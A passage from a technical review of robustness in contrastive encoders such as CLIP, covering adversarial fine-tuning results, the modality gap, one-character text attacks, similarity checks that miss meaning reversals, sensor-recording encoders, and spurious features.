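|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
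| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with two penalties | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with their class names. PMG-AFT adds a penalty for predictions that differ from the original CLIP's, and TGA-ZSR guides the encoder's attention to the parts of the picture that match the class name. TGA-ZSR looks like one of the best defences under PGD but is no better than the original CLIP under AutoAttack, so its PGD score is a poor measure of its robustness.

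Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, keeps CLIP's own contrastive loss and trains on a million images and captions from the web. It did better than TeCoA on both clean and attacked images, but it changes the data as well as the loss. When they instead used the contrastive loss on ImageNet photographs with captions written by a language model, the results were better than with earlier methods but worse than with web data. The contrastive loss and the web data therefore both seem to help.

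One of the two penalties in the last row discourages displacement by keeping the embedding of an attacked picture close to that of the clean picture and to the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked picture. Adding it alone raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.07 points. The other penalty, which acts on the predicted matches between images and captions, added about 2.5 points under attack. The contrastive loss is already computed on attacked pictures, which may have left little displacement for the first penalty to reduce.

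Robustness also fell quickly beyond the limit used in training. The best version kept 20.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255.

Training an encoder to resist small attacks can make it less accurate on unattacked images, including those from natural distribution shifts that CLIP normally handles well. On four ImageNet variants, AdvFLYP with both penalties raised average accuracy under PGD from 2.91% to 20.64% but lowered average clean accuracy from 41.89% to 33.29%. On ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them, clean accuracy fell from 29.71% to 13.32%.

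Robust fine-tuning can sharply reduce clean accuracy on unfamiliar data such as satellite images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that three robust fine-tuning methods lowered CLIP's clean accuracy on the EuroSAT dataset from 42.55% to between 16.36% and 21.10%. The paper's own defence, which leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a computed counter-perturbation to each image at test time, reached 53.51% on clean images and 20.19% under PGD at 1/255. The example of TGA-ZSR is a reason to be cautious about the 20.19% figure until it holds up under a stronger attack.

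### The gap between images and captions

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the hypersphere, whereas perfect alignment would give an image and its caption the same embedding. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) links this separation, the modality gap, to robustness, which it defines as the probability that an image keeps the same nearest caption when noise is added to the captions' embeddings.

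Suppose two captions lie 0.6 apart, and the gap separates an image from them by 0.8, at a right angle to the line between them. Measured along that line, the image is 0.2 from one caption and 0.4 from the other. Its squared distances to the captions are then 0.68 and 0.80. Without the gap, they would be 0.04 and 0.16. In both cases, the same caption is nearest and the squared distances differ by 0.12.

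Now let noise move the two captions by equal and opposite random amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each entry. This changes the difference between the squared distances by four times the dot product of the noise with the vector from the midpoint to the image. The change has a standard deviation of

4 × 0.02 × √(0.1² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.064

with the gap, but only 4 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.008 without it. Noise therefore changes the nearest caption about 3% of the time with the gap and practically never without it.

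Chowers and colleagues prove this effect for gaps at a right angle to the directions in which the captions vary. They also prove that closing such a gap leaves the nearest caption unchanged when there is no noise. In their experiments, shifting all text embeddings towards the image embeddings made several pretrained models more robust to Gaussian noise in the embeddings without changing clean accuracy. The shift also made the models more robust to rounding the embeddings to fewer distinct values, which a search engine might do to save storage.

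Noise in an embedding is different from noise in an input. When Chowers and colleagues reworded the texts, the embeddings moved mostly along the directions in which texts already differ, which violated the theorem's assumptions. Closing the gap still improved accuracy on reworded texts, though they did not test noisy images in this way. Replacing the template "a photo of a dog" with a similar phrase can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%.

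### One changed letter

Pixel noise has no exact equivalent in text, where even the smallest edit replaces a whole character. Abad Rocamora and colleagues let an attacker change one character in a news item, then used CLIP's text encoder to identify the item's topic. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 44.7% for the smallest model and from 67.3% to 35.8% for the largest. The attacker chose the most damaging character, so these figures do not measure the effect of ordinary typing mistakes.

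Their defence, LEAF, applies FARE's objective to text. For each training sentence, it tries a change at 50 random positions and selects the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and selects the one that moves the embedding furthest. Training pulls the altered sentence's embedding back towards the clean sentence's original embedding. Starting from a CLIP model with a FARE image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.2%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on news and about two points on ImageNet.

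Training on random edits, without searching for the worst one, gave about half of this benefit (9.9 points instead of 18.7). Random noise protects much less against attacks on images. A likely reason is that a sentence allows only a limited number of one-character edits, so random draws often include harmful ones.

The same models were also more stable when searching for pictures that match a caption, which tests whether neighbours stay the same. The original small model ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of clean captions and for 30.7% after two adversarial character changes. With robust encoders, the figures were 48.7% and 40.2%.

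LEAF does not allow edits that create a new English word, because changing one letter can turn one object's name into another's. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped this rule, the text encoder still became more robust on news, but the model's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% before text training to 65.5%. This is probably because training without the rule pulled together words with different meanings, such as "cat" and "car".

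### Reversed meanings

Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" in an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between two such instructions, which is a distance of 0.28. The encoder was part of a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning and raises an alarm when similarity falls below 0.60. The program missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, including weaker obligations ("should" for "must") and altered quantities.

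In all 180 of Frias's comparisons, covering nine encoder set-ups and 20 original texts, reversing a text's meaning moved its embedding less than paraphrasing it. This is partly because people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured how many words each pair of texts shared as a proportion of all the words in either. The average was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full paraphrases.

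When the reversals and paraphrases shared about the same proportion of words with the original, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. Meaning therefore affects the embeddings, but wording affects them more. With word overlap matched, the two best encoders placed a random reversal further from its original than a random paraphrase from its own 79–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder in the audited program was close to chance on the balanced test as a whole.

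Changing the threshold does not solve the problem, because the best value depends on how much the wording has changed, and the program does not have that information. The tests used only ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and word overlap, and one person wrote or generated all the texts. The exact percentages may not hold for other material, but other work reports similar results. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that similarity between text embeddings mainly reflects topic and largely misses negation.

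Contrastive training may encourage text encoders to neglect negation. Wang and Isola's text encoders, for example, learned from neighbouring sentences, which usually share a topic even if one contradicts the other. Pulling the representations of these sentences together trains the encoder to represent their topic but does little to train it to represent negation.

But contrastive training cannot be the only cause. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, an encoder trained mainly on translation. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. Some contrastive encoders also separate opposites comparatively well. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), replacing a word with an antonym rotated the sentence embedding more than replacing it with a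 synonym did. The antonym angle was about 50% larger for SimCSE, a contrastive encoder, and about 15% larger for OpenELM, a language model.

A better test would control changes in meaning and wording separately. *Sentence Smith* (2025) can do this automatically by converting a sentence into a graph of its meaning, making one change to the graph, such as adding a negation, and generating a new sentence from it. A second model then checks that the meaning has changed. The method works only in English, and the graphs leave out some information about tense and about what a negation applies to.

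Training an encoder to notice such changes can make it generalise less well when searching for relevant texts. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports this effect for edits that add a negation, swap subject and object or attach an adjective to a different noun. How far a negation should move an embedding depends on what the embedding is used for. Someone looking for documents about a drug may want both those that recommend it and those that warn against it, but a program that checks medical instructions has to keep them apart.

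### Sensor and medical recordings

Contrastive encoders also work with recordings from wearable sensors and medical devices. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* introduces SLIP, which uses a recording and its automatically generated description as a positive pair. Each description has three paraphrases, and one is picked at random during training, so the texts vary more than the recordings do.

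A linear classifier on SLIP's frozen encoder averaged 77.14% accuracy over 11 datasets that the encoder was not trained on, compared with 76.20% for a supervised network trained on each task. This is evidence that SLIP's embeddings remain useful when the device, the sampling rate and the task change. The medical results are weaker evidence of this. On stroke detection, five different models scored exactly 90.91%, probably by always predicting the more common outcome, and SLIP scored 91.67%.

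These tests measure accuracy on new datasets, so they don't show how far a known amount of sensor noise would move an embedding. SLIP's positive pairs don't include clean and noisy versions of the same recording, so its training doesn't directly reward stability under such noise. A direct test would add noise of known strengths to heart or movement recordings and measure the relative displacement of their embeddings. Choi and colleagues came closer in their robot experiments, which used sensor errors of known size, but they measured the robot's success rather than displacement.

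### When both copies share a misleading clue

Alignment removes from the representation only what differs between the members of a positive pair. Suppose most photographs of cows in a dataset also show grass. Two crops of one photograph will usually both contain grass, so an encoder can align them perfectly while relying on it. The encoder may then place a photograph of a cow on a beach far from those of other cows. Grass is a spurious feature here because it often accompanies the class without defining it.

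Augmentations influence which of these features the network learns. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows that, without suitable augmentations, contrastive training emphasises spurious noise instead of signal. Cropping and resizing helped the network learn some meaningful features, but the network still relied on the mix of colours, which two crops of a photograph usually share. Changing the colours removes this similarity, but neither cropping nor colour changes reliably remove background features, such as the grass behind a cow.

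*Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the order in which an encoder learns. Early in training, the encoder relies on the few directions in latent space along which embeddings vary most. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues) finds that spurious features tend to occupy these directions because they are easy to learn. The embeddings then use few dimensions, which is a form of partial collapse.

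Ghanooni and colleagues address this by adding a term to the loss that makes the variance more equal across directions. Suppose that grass produces a variance of 9 along one direction and the animal's shape a variance of 1 along another. Ninety per cent of the mean squared distance between photographs then comes from the grass. If the variances become equal, half comes from each, and the shape has more influence on which photographs become neighbours. The method needs no labels or list of spurious features. The researchers report consistent gains in robustness and in performance on new tasks for both SimCLR and SimSiam, a similar method without negatives.

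"Robustness" here means accuracy when a spurious feature no longer helps, which is different from how little a representation moves under noise. The remedy could increase that movement, since equalising variances can make a linear encoder more sensitive to faint noise. This need not happen in a deep encoder, which can adapt its features as it trains, but testing accuracy on data with spurious features cannot rule it out.

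A different spectral penalty was clearly harmful. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested three penalties on photographs of celebrities' faces, using worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the subgroup that a model handles worst. One penalty reduces the share of the total variance that lies along the direction associated with a misleading attribute. Across five training methods, worst-group accuracy was between 0.6% and 46.7% with this penalty and between 61.1% and 82.8% with another, which acts on the average embeddings within each class. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large. The variance penalty lowered the paper's own measure of bias the most, but according to the paper, it reduced accuracy because the suppressed direction also carried information that the classifier needed.
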